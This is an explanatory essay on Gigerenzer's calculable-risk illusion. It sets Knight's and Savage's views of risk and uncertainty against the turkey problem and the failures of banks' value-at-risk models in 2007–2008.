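# The Calculable-Risk Illusion: Gigerenzer on Mistaking Uncertainty for Known Risk

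## What is the calculable-risk illusion?

The calculable-risk illusion is the mistake of treating an uncertain situation like a lottery with known odds. Someone who makes it lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and decides by calculation, even though the list is incomplete or little evidence supports the probabilities. The error is a central theme in the work of Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who led a research group on decision-making at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and later directed the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam. In *Risk Savvy* (2014), a book for general readers, he argues that anyone can learn to deal with risk, and that simple rules often beat complicated calculation when the future is hard to foresee.

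### Certainty, known risk and uncertainty

In chapter 2 of *Risiko*, the German edition of the book, Gigerenzer (2013) sorts situations into certainty, known risk and uncertainty. Under certainty, the person deciding knows what will happen. Very little is certain in this sense, and his closest example is the return of Halley's comet, which he says we know almost for sure. Known risk is "a world where all alternatives, consequences, and probabilities are known" (English wording as reprinted in Farnam Street's *Certainty Is an Illusion*). His examples are lotteries and slot machines. Everything else is uncertainty, where the person deciding lacks some of that information, as when choosing whom to marry or which shares to buy, or predicting the next earthquake.

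The distinction between known risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight and the statistician Leonard Savage. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, match logic to certainty, probability theory and statistics to known risk, and heuristics to uncertainty. They also loosen the definition of known risk to include cases where someone can estimate the probabilities reliably. In *Risk Savvy*, Gigerenzer likewise treats the risk of thrombosis from the contraceptive pill as known, because researchers had counted cases and found about one in 7,000 women on an older type of pill and two in 7,000 on a newer one. Yet his diagram puts "health" under uncertainty. Both classifications can be right if a subject like health includes both known risks and uncertainties, and he does say that most real problems are a mixture.

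Uncertainty varies in degree. In mild cases, the decision-maker can list every possible outcome and only has to estimate some quantities from limited data. In the most extreme cases, often called radical uncertainty, nobody can even list the possible outcomes. Gigerenzer calls all of these cases "uncertainty", which makes his evidence harder to interpret, because some of it comes from mild cases while his most serious warnings are about extreme ones.

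Gigerenzer's evidence for heuristics is an example. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. An investor uses one when splitting money equally among several funds without estimating which will do best. Ignoring information can improve a prediction. In *Rationales Entscheiden unter Ungewissheit ≠ Rationales Entscheiden unter Risiko*, a lecture on why rational decisions under uncertainty differ from those under risk, Gigerenzer shows this with data on Chicago's public high schools. The task is to say which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate, given 18 facts about each, such as class size and teachers' income. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates how much weight each fact deserves. A heuristic called tallying ignores the weights and counts how many facts point to each school.

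With all the data available for fitting, regression picked the right school 72% of the time and tallying 64%. The researchers then split the data in half at random, set up both methods on one half, tested them on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. Regression's accuracy fell to 54%, while tallying's fell only to 62%. Regression had fitted its weights to chance patterns in the first half that did not recur in the second.

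Across 20 such comparisons, tallying's average lead in prediction fell to one percentage point (69% against 68%), though another heuristic, which decides by the first good clue that separates the two options, reached 72%. Gigerenzer calls this an existence proof, meaning that heuristics can predict better, not that they always do. The tests also involved only mild uncertainty, since the researchers knew every school and every variable in advance. And tallying is itself a linear model with equal weights, as Neth and Gigerenzer note, so a statistician could take the results as advice to use a simpler statistical model.

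### Two errors, and a name

People can mistake a known risk for certainty, or they can mistake uncertainty for a known risk, which is the calculable-risk illusion. Gigerenzer's term "illusion of certainty" means believing that something is certain when it is not. To measure how common this is, he surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 German adults in face-to-face interviews, asking which tests on a list were absolutely certain. Only 4% chose a professional horoscope, but 44% chose mammography, 63% HIV tests, 63% fingerprints and 78% DNA tests.

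All of these can be wrong. Mammograms miss about a tenth of cancers. In 1998 the FBI sent law-enforcement laboratories two prints from a getaway car and the fingerprints of the accused, and one laboratory in five found no match. The German question used the word *sicher*, which can mean "safe" as well as "certain". A few of the 44% may have meant that a mammogram does no harm, but this probably explains little of the result, since a horoscope does no physical harm either and hardly anyone chose it.

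If a woman thinks that a mammogram cannot err, someone can correct her fairly simply by telling her the error rate. Mistaking uncertainty for known risk is harder to correct, because the person already has numbers and there may be no better ones to offer.

Gigerenzer calls this mistake the "turkey illusion" in *Risk Savvy*. Times Higher Education's review of the book lists it beside the "certainty illusion", and JMP, a maker of statistical software, also reports him using the phrase "turkey illusion". "Calculable-risk illusion" describes the error more literally and fits his vocabulary, since he speaks of *berechenbare Risiken* (calculable risks) in the lecture. Neth and Gigerenzer describe a collective form of the illusion, the belief that logic and probability theory are enough for every important problem, and give large banks' risk calculations as an example.

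### Where probabilities come from

Gigerenzer attributes the error partly to the word "probability" having three meanings. Some probabilities are frequencies, which come from counting; life insurers worked out the chance of death at each age from tables of past deaths. Others come from design. We can tell that a symmetrical die has a 1/6 probability of landing on six without rolling it, and a manufacturer can build a slot machine to pay out 80% of what players put in. The third kind is degree of belief, or how strongly someone believes a claim. Gigerenzer traces it to the courts, where judges had to decide how much to trust a witness, and to arguments about the testimony for miracles.

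Counting yields known risks only where there are plenty of data, and design only where somebody understands the mechanism completely. But a person can have a degree of belief about anything, and it follows the same arithmetic as the odds on a die and is written the same way. Gigerenzer warns that mathematical probability then seems to apply to every conceivable problem, and people stop using other tools, such as rules of thumb.

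Gigerenzer illustrates the difference with the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. An analyst can estimate it from the number of past accidents, the design of the plant, the beliefs of experts, or some combination of these. The estimates can differ widely, and may depend on the analyst's politics or on who is paying. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell how the analyst arrived at it, so Gigerenzer advises always asking.

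Gigerenzer objects to people concluding, once they have put a number on a degree of belief, that calculation is all they need. He does not argue here that degrees of belief are meaningless, or that nobody should put a number on one.

### The turkey's arithmetic

*Risk savvy*, City A.M.'s review, retells the example behind the name, which is about a turkey that understands basic probability theory. A farmer brings the turkey corn every day. It is wary at first but grows more confident each week. After 100 days it is almost certain that the farmer's arrival means food, but just before Christmas the farmer kills it.

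The story is much older than Gigerenzer's book. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told it about a chicken in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), to ask what reason a past pattern gives us to expect it to continue. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, changed the chicken to a turkey that had been fed for 1,000 days. *Turkey Problem*, an online note on the idea, traces his version to Russell's.

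A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts numbers on the turkey's confidence. Suppose there is a fixed but unknown chance p that the farmer brings food on any given day, and that at the start the turkey regards every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n feedings in a row, the probability of another is the average of p, with each value weighted by how probable it makes those n feedings:

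P(food tomorrow) = ∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This gives 1/2 before the first feeding, 2/3 after one, 11/12 after ten, and 101/102, or about 99%, after 100. Because the probability rises with each feeding, the turkey is most confident on the evening before its death.

The turkey's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that each day was like a draw from an urn with a fixed mixture of balls, when the farmer had a date in mind for killing it. The turkey didn't know why the farmer was feeding it. Its list of outcomes was formally complete, since "food" and "no food" cover every possible day, though "no food" is a poor description of day 101, when the turkey was killed.

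Laplace's assumptions are also less reassuring than the story suggests, because the 99% probability of food applies only to the next morning. After n feedings, the probability of food on every one of the next m days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 feedings, the turkey should therefore put the probability of another 100 days of food at only 101/201, just over 50%.

The turkey story is an imperfect example of a world in which nobody can know the odds. The farmer knows when the turkey will be killed, and a better-informed turkey on the same farm would face a known risk. Gigerenzer's own first rule for reading a percentage is to ask "percent of what?", and this turkey counts days. If it could have counted the farm's earlier turkeys instead, it would have found that few of them lived past December and been more alarmed.

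### Would Bayes' theorem have saved it?

A defender of probability can reply that the turkey merely picked a bad model. Laplace's rule is one application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and the theorem works equally well with other starting assumptions. Take a turkey with two hypotheses. It gives 99% to "the farmer will feed me for ever" and 1% to "the farmer will feed me for 100 days and then kill me". The theorem multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Both hypotheses predict every one of the first 100 feedings with certainty, so on the evening of day 100 the turkey calculates:

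P(killed tomorrow) = (0.01 × 1)/(0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

A hundred feedings have not reassured the turkey at all. Its expectation of food even falls, as it should, from 100% on each of the first 100 days to 99% on day 101. The growing confidence in the original story therefore comes from Laplace's assumptions, not from probability theory itself.

The two turkeys' estimates are nearly the same on that last evening. The turkey using Laplace's rule gives "no food" a probability of 1/102, or 0.98%, and the turkey with two hypotheses gives it 1%. But the second turkey knows that its 1% is the chance of being killed by morning. If someone has left the gate open, that is a good reason to walk out, whereas a 1% chance of missing a meal is not.

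I think the reply refutes the claim that probability theory must mislead the turkey. It does much less to show how to get a trustworthy probability.

The feedings never tested the 1%, because the turkey would be fed every day until the danger struck, just as it would if it were safe. A turkey that began with 30% would still hold 30% on day 100, one that began with one in a million would still hold one in a million, and the feedings could not show which was right. Feedings do count against a hypothesis with an earlier date. For example, the probability of "50 days and then death" drops to zero when food arrives on day 51.

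The turkey also could not have given slaughter a 1% probability without first thinking of it. Bayes' theorem shifts probability among the hypotheses on a list but cannot add a new one. Gigerenzer argues in his lecture that nobody can construct a prior distribution (the set of starting probabilities) without knowing all the alternatives and their consequences. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, also hold that Bayesian optimisation is not feasible when the decision-maker does not know the alternatives for sure.

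A Bayesian can prudently set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of". But using Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of 100 feedings if that hypothesis were true, and the hypothesis is too vague to determine it, so the turkey would have to make up that number too.

Heuristics would not obviously save the turkey either. "Expect tomorrow to be like today" is about as simple as a rule can be and ignores nearly all information, but it leads to the same outcome. According to JMP's report, Gigerenzer advises knowing the state space, which means allowing for possibilities that nobody has yet witnessed. A turkey could follow that advice using either probabilities or heuristics, but it would first have to learn that farmers raise turkeys for slaughter.

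## Did Knight and Savage draw the same line?

In *The rationality wars*, a personal account of disputes over what rational choice is, Gigerenzer (2024) takes the distinction between risk and uncertainty from Frank Knight and defines it using Leonard Savage's idea of a small world. The two ideas fit together less neatly than this suggests. Knight separated probabilities people can measure from those they cannot. Savage had no use for that distinction because he thought a probability was always someone's opinion. His small worlds are about how much detail a decision-maker considers.

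### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If competition were perfect and everyone knew the future, the price of a product would equal the cost of making it. Chance alone does not change this. Some champagne bottles burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so makers include the loss in the price, as they do the cost of labour. An insurer covering many buildings can treat fire losses the same way, although the owner of a single building cannot. Profit must therefore come from something that people cannot pool in this way.

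Knight distinguishes three kinds of probability by how people arrive at them. People calculate an *a priori* probability, as with dice, and count cases to get a *statistical* one, as with the share of buildings that burn down. These two correspond to Gigerenzer's design and frequencies. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on the third kind, an *estimate*, because there are too few similar cases to count. Knight uses "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

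The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out, and then how far to trust that estimate. Knight warns that people confuse this degree of confidence with a probability because both take the form of a fraction between 0 and 1. He was describing something very close to the calculable-risk illusion some ninety years before *Risk Savvy*.

Yet Knight did not tell businessmen to stop making such estimates, which he thought they could hardly avoid. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, points out that Knight treated every economic uncertainty as a choice between a smaller reward expected with more confidence and a larger one expected with less, which is a gamble with degrees of belief in place of odds.

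Knight did not think the boundary was sharp either. He writes that estimates differ from statistical probabilities as "a matter of degree only". No two buildings are exactly alike, and if all buildings were identical and stood in identical conditions, either all of them would burn or none would. At the other extreme, almost every decision resembles some others. Someone could count how other factory extensions had fared, or how often this manufacturer's judgement had proved right on all sorts of questions. Knight thought that people rely on such track records all the time, though rarely with actual figures.

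Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014), in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics*, put a priori and statistical probabilities under risk and estimates under uncertainty. They go beyond Knight by adding situations where some options or outcomes are unknown. Knight came close to this when he said that profit disappears only if people know every possibility and its probability. But his three kinds of probability depend on whether there are similar cases to count. The manufacturer might be able to list every outcome that matters to him and still have no way to measure the chances.

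### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972; first edition 1954) starts from choices in *Foundations of Statistics*. In his best-known example, a man offers to finish making an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten. The man can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
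|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

"Good" and "rotten" are *states*, meaning descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* assigns one consequence to each state, so each row of the table is an act.

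Savage then proposes seven postulates for preferences between acts. One requires a consistent order, so that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Another formalises part of what he calls the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the next election, and also knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it without knowing the winner. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates chooses as if they had given each state a probability and each consequence a utility (a number for how much they want it), and picked the act with the highest expected utility.

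Some made-up utilities show how this works. Let a six-egg omelette be worth 6, a five-egg omelette 5 and no omelette 0. Subtract 0.5 for washing a saucer, and ignore the waste of a good egg. If p is the probability that the egg is good, the expected utilities are:

- bowl: 6p
- saucer: 5.5p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + p
- throw away: 5

The man should use the bowl if p is above 0.9, the saucer if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the bin if it is below 0.5. Conversely, if he has these utilities and reaches for a saucer, his p must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. Bets can narrow the range. If he would rather have a prize depend on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, he considers a good egg more probable than heads.

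A small world is not the same as a known risk, because the probabilities Savage uses don't have to be accurate or come from observed frequencies, such as a count of rotten eggs. Savage called these probabilities personal, and he believed that two reasonable people with the same information could hold different ones. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly. As long as her bets are consistent, they satisfy Savage's postulates, even though her probabilities differ from the wheel's.

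### What Savage called ridiculous

Savage treats a whole plan as a single act. "Break into bowl" should be several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He sums up this approach with the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasts it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing one plan now for the rest of your life, covering every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", and adds that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

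In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) take Savage to mean that it is ridiculous to apply his theory to large-world problems, which they describe as involving uncertainty and ignorance. Gigerenzer takes him to exclude from the theory situations where unforeseen events could happen and intractable problems, in which no person or computer could work out the best course of action.

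The passage supports Gigerenzer on intractable problems. Chess has fixed rules, so a complete list of positions would cover everything that can happen in a game, but there are far too many positions to examine. The passage gives him much less support on unforeseen events. Savage says that the life plan is ridiculous because making it is far beyond human powers. He explicitly rejects another reason, that people might regret the plan if things did not turn out as they had anticipated.

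Savage also defends small worlds immediately afterwards. He argues that crossing bridges when you come to them means confining your attention to a world small enough that you can look before you leap. He has no rule for choosing such a world and considers the choice a matter of judgement and experience.

Gigerenzer's version of a small world is stricter than Savage's, since it requires people to know every future state and every consequence for certain. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, Savage splits each of the two states according to the answer, making four. He also says that consequences in small worlds are typically uncertain. His example is Jones, who is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value to Jones of owning the convertible, which looks like a definite outcome, depends on whether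 he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether his family stays healthy and whether prices rise.

For Savage, a small world covers the same possibilities as a larger one but ignores some differences between states. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state, though it covers 2,048 combinations of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. The turkey's list of "food" and "no food" is a small world of this sort. Savage does mention leaving states out, but only when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

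He knew that a coarse world could mislead, and worked out how. Suppose Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a dull one are equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 3 to him in a sunny summer but only 1 in a dull one. If he can have a ticket that wins the car in one kind of summer or the other, he will choose the sunny one. An observer who treats "the convertible" as a single prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones thinks sunshine more likely. Savage's formula gives the probability that the observer would infer:

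Q(sunny) = (0.5 × 3)/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

Jones's choices can satisfy every postulate even though 75% is not what he believes. In Savage's terms, a small world that satisfies the postulates is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the larger world.

This supports Gigerenzer better than the passage he quotes, because it shows that consistent choices in a small world can give the wrong odds. But Savage could show this only by comparing the small world with a complete "grand" one, a device he used "tongue in cheek". He had considered using the entire history of the universe, past and future, as the world for every decision, but his main objection was that this description is vague and probably can't be made precise.

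Binmore connects the famous passage to missing states. On his reading, Savage expected people to begin with gut feelings rather than a ready-made set of probabilities. Someone would imagine each possible course of events, ask herself what she would believe after it, and adjust these beliefs until they were consistent, so that they all followed by Bayes' theorem from a single set of starting probabilities. But she can do this only if she can consider every possible course of events in advance. In science she cannot, and nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. After such a large surprise, she has good reason to rethink everything, including beliefs that Bayes' theorem would have told her to keep.

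Binmore goes beyond what Savage wrote, but the step is reasonable. If people cannot plan for too long a list of states, they certainly cannot plan for states nobody has thought of. Savage's son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also takes the picnic remark to mean that his father's approach yields optimal choices only in small worlds.

### Unknown odds and missing outcomes

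People can know every possible outcome without knowing the odds. The standard example is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The version Binmore uses contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

Most people would rather bet on red than on black. They typically also prefer a bet on "black or white" to a bet on "red or white". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse, since white counts equally on both sides. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if a white ball comes out.

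Under Savage's theory, people should settle on some probability for black and bet accordingly. Knight had described a similar urn forty years before Ellsberg, with unknown numbers of red and black balls. He accepted that someone who had to bet would in practice treat the colours as equally likely.

Binmore and two colleagues found very little reluctance to bet on unknown odds when they gave their subjects less reason to suspect a rigged draw. This suggests that subjects in other experiments may have considered a state that the experimenters had left off their list, in which the experimenters were cheating. Binmore does not count the result as a triumph for Savage's theory, which still seemed to apply only to subjects who had passed some other test of rationality.

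Gigerenzer now uses "ambiguity" for cases where all the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not, such as a slot machine with an undisclosed bias. He reserves "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can know all the possibilities, which others call radical uncertainty. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) already used this narrower definition, whereas *Risk Savvy* also applied the term to cases where only the probabilities are unknown.

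The narrower definition fits Savage better, because it allows a small world to have unknown odds, but it fits Knight worse, because Knight's manufacturer may lack only a way to measure the chances. Gigerenzer also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes for a similar distinction, but Keynes's examples include whether there would be a European war and what copper would cost twenty years ahead. The possible outcomes in these examples are known, since war either comes or does not and a price is a number, but Keynes had no basis for the odds.

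Adding "something else happens" would complete any list, but it causes trouble for Savage's theory as well as Bayes' theorem, because Savage requires every act to have a consequence in every state. A company's managers cannot say what launching a new product would be worth if "something else" happened, so they cannot calculate whether to launch it. Gigerenzer's view that even subjective probabilities are meaningless in such cases seems too strong, since the managers could say whether they think "something else" is more likely than a six on a die, even though they have no utility to multiply the probability by. Binmore proposes that, after a surprise, people keep their old probabilities for events they had already considered and give the new ones a range, like the range from 0 to 2/3 for black.

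### Can people put a probability on anything?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage that Gigerenzer quotes, Friedman writes that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Gigerenzer replies that Friedman misconstrued Knight by taking uncertainty to mean only that probabilities are missing. That is unfair to Friedman, since Knight did define uncertainty by whether people can measure the probability.

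Gigerenzer's stronger reply is empirical. He cites a 2014 review in which Daniel Friedman and three other economists examined 50 years of research and found that utility functions predicted new choices poorly or not at all. Ellsberg's urn is also evidence against Milton Friedman's view, because the choices people usually make do not fit any set of probabilities. Binmore adds that deriving probabilities from bets requires someone who is always ready to take one side of any bet, and he doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. Even if people did always act on probabilities, that would not make the probabilities reliable, and Knight, who agreed that businessmen form them, doubted their value.

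Savage's defence of small worlds is harder to answer. Gigerenzer, following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, describes Savage's approach as converting the real problem into a small world, calculating the best act there, and hoping that the answer carries over. The alternative is to stop looking for the best act and look instead for heuristics that do well in the real problem. "Hoping" understates the case for the first approach a little, because Savage thought that people could enlarge almost any small world to satisfy his postulates without overwhelming difficulty, and that they had plenty of practice in choosing small worlds.

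Still, satisfying the postulates produces only a pseudo-microcosm, and Savage could not say in general how to choose a good small world. Heuristics have a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide which clues to use. So whether a simplified calculation or a simple rule does better has to be tested in each field. Binmore thinks Savage's theory is as good a modelling tool as any now available, and objects only to the claim that it is the one rational way to decide everything.

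### If the difference is one of degree

Neth, Gigerenzer and two colleagues accepted in 2014 that risk and uncertainty are the ends of a continuum, much as Knight had. The psychologists Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig have since argued that, in this research programme, uncertainty is a property of a person and an environment together. The same farmyard could then be uncertain for the turkey and predictable for the farmer. If they are right, there is no fixed point at which the belief that risk can be calculated becomes an illusion.

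But a difference of degree can be large, and sometimes people can measure it. Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn regards every number of black balls from 0 to 20 as equally likely. The average is 10, so they give black a probability of 1/3, the same as red, and Savage's theory would have them bet on either colour equally readily. Now they draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Whatever its colour, the probability of red on the next draw is still 1/3, because they already knew how many red balls there were. But if the ball was black, and k is the number of black balls:

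P(black again) = average of k² ÷ (30 × average of k) = 136.7 ÷ 300 ≈ 46%.

One draw has raised the probability of black from 33% to 46% and left red at 33%. Before the draw, the two probabilities of 1/3 were equally good guides to a single bet, but someone who thought them equally settled would have seen no point in drawing a test ball first. Treating them as equally settled is a mild form of the calculable-risk illusion, and a follower of Savage can accept that it is a mistake. The illusion is more serious the less evidence there is behind a number. It is worst when the next ball could be a colour that nobody had listed, because then there is no formula for how far to revise.

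## Did bank risk models before 2008 commit the error?

Gigerenzer's main example of the illusion is how large banks measured risk before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Neth and Gigerenzer write that the banks' value-at-risk calculations "missed every crisis and prevented none". The models failed badly in the crisis, but much of the failure came from ordinary statistical mistakes that better calculation could have reduced.

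### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Suppose a bank holds a $100 million portfolio whose daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The 99% one-day VaR is therefore $2.33 million, and the bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Risk managers call such a day an exception or a breach.

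VaR doesn't show how large the losses beyond it might be. People often take it for the worst possible loss, which Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, calls a misconception. To estimate the losses beyond VaR, the bank must assume a shape for the whole distribution, and the bell curve makes large losses extremely rare. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that under a bell curve, a daily loss of five standard deviations, or $5 million here, should happen about once in 14,000 years.

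Many banks calculated VaR without assuming a bell curve. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks for the Federal Reserve, three of which used historical simulation. In this method, a bank takes the price changes from each day of the past few years, calculates how each day's changes would affect its present holdings, and finds the loss it would have exceeded on 1% of those days. The method doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that tomorrow will be like a day drawn at random from those years, much as the turkey assumed that tomorrow would be like the days before.

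### What happened in 2007 and 2008

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, announced that one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues reply that under a bell curve even one such loss should occur only about once in 10¹³⁵ years. They compare its likelihood to that of winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

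Viniar was talking about a fund. For the banks' own trading, Jorion compares the number of VaR breaches at five of them with the number they should have expected:

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

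Despite Viniar's remark, Goldman had fewer breaches in 2007 than its VaR implied. UBS did worst, and reported another 50 breaches in 2008. But its breaches in summer 2007 were its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report on the trade website Risk.net. If each trading day had carried an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of none in nine years would have been less than one in six billion. So UBS's VaR, which was much too low by late 2007, had been much too high for years before that.

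O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern at five unnamed banks. From the early 2000s to the end of the crisis, four of the five had breaches on a share of days statistically indistinguishable from the intended 1%. But nearly all of the breaches came after June 2007, when the rate was between 2.7% and 4% at three of the banks and about 5% and 10% at the other two. Most of these models would have passed a check of their long-run average breach rate. Breaches were rare before June 2007 partly because banks counted fees and interest in their daily trading results but left them out of VaR.

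"Missed every crisis" is therefore a fair description for 2007. It also fits an earlier study that O'Brien and Szerszen cite. The six large US banks in that study had VaRs that were generally too cautious, but they had a cluster of breaches after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

The "prevented none" claim is harder to test because a crisis that never happened leaves no record. VaR did help Goldman. Jorion recounts that in December 2006 the bank noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several days in a row. Managers investigated and cut the bank's exposure months before the mortgage market collapsed. Other banks got no such warning. All 29 of UBS's VaR breaches in 2007 came in the second half of the year, and *Exceptions to the rule*, a later Risk.net article, concludes that supervisors cannot use breaches to predict which banks will fail.

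### Calm years, thin tails or no stable distribution

The banks could have gone wrong by estimating from unusually calm years, by using a distribution that understated the probability of large losses, or by assuming a stable distribution where there was none. Only the last is the calculable-risk illusion in its strong form. The first two are mistakes in applying probability theory, and a statistician would know how to look for them.

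The calm years before the crisis explain much of the models' failure. US share prices were unusually steady from 2004 to 2006, and by Jorion's account a VaR model using a typical one-year window began to lag behind actual volatility in mid-2007. In the $100 million example, suppose the true standard deviation doubles to 2% while the bank keeps using 1%. Losses above $2.33 million then occur on 12% of days, or about 31 days a year, close to what UBS reported for 2007. The loss that should have come once in 14,000 years now comes about every eight months. But doubling is not enough to explain Viniar's 25-standard-deviation moves, which would be ordinary bad days only if volatility were about ten times the estimate.

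A model's thin tails can explain losses of that size. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb applies Bayes' theorem to such claims. At least two partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called its losses a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb treats this as evidence that they had the wrong distribution. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard fat-tailed alternative to the bell curve. If it has the same standard deviation as the bell curve, a ten-standard-deviation loss happens about once in 19 years. Someone who started a million to one in favour of the bell curve should, after seeing that loss, give it a probability of less than one in 20 trillion.

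The choice of distribution matters more than Dowd and colleagues allow. They dismiss fat tails as an excuse for Goldman, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave a 25-standard-deviation loss impossibly rare. With the same t-distribution, though, such a loss would occur about once in 300 years. If the days were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 22 million years, so explaining "several days in a row" requires bad days to cluster as well as fat tails.

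Fatter tails also change VaR little. In the example, the t-distribution raises the 99% VaR only from $2.33 million to $2.62 million, because the two curves differ mostly further out in the tail.

O'Brien and Szerszen's tests fit this. Using each bank's own trading results, they estimated several alternative models from the previous two years and used them to forecast VaR for the following day, which the models had not seen. The most successful were GARCH models, in which volatility changes from day to day:

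σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σ²ₜ is the forecast variance for day t, and εₜ₋₁ is the previous day's surprise, so a large loss raises the next day's forecast. With normally distributed surprises, this model had fewer breaches in the crisis than simple historical simulation, and they no longer clustered. Adding fatter tails moderately reduced breaches at three banks but increased them at the two with the most extreme losses. One reason is that a t-distribution makes huge losses more likely at a given volatility, so the volatility estimate rises less after one occurs. Every version still had too many breaches in the crisis.

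Letting volatility change thus did more good than fattening the tails, which points to calm-year estimates as the larger problem for one-day VaR.

### The mortgage losses

The case for the illusion is stronger for mortgages, which caused the most damaging losses. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranches absorbed losses first, so the top ones were safe unless very many borrowers defaulted together. The probability of that depended on how correlated the defaults were. If two borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance that both default is 0.25% if their defaults are independent but 5% if they always default together.

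Rating agencies estimated this correlation from years when house prices were rising, and their estimate was too low. UBS then treated top-rated tranches like ordinary top-rated corporate bonds. The bank lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007.

This resembles the turkey's mistake, since the data contained no example of the event that mattered. But everyone could list a fall in house prices as a possibility. Jorion also cites the finance researcher Gunter Löffler, who found that standard statistical models of US house prices would have given a range of forecasts that included the actual fall. The probabilities were badly estimated, but someone could probably have calculated something useful.

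Risk calculations were much less useful after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Governments suddenly restricted short selling (betting on a fall in a share's price), which wrecked many hedges. To foresee the consequences of Lehman's failure, a bank would have needed to know who owed money to whom across the whole financial system, and Jorion describes this as uncertainty in Knight's sense. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a study by economists and psychologists including Gigerenzer, gives further reasons to doubt that crises have a stable distribution. Two banks that look identical can do very different amounts of damage when they fail, depending on their place in the financial network. People's beliefs about the economy also affect it, as do the models traders use.

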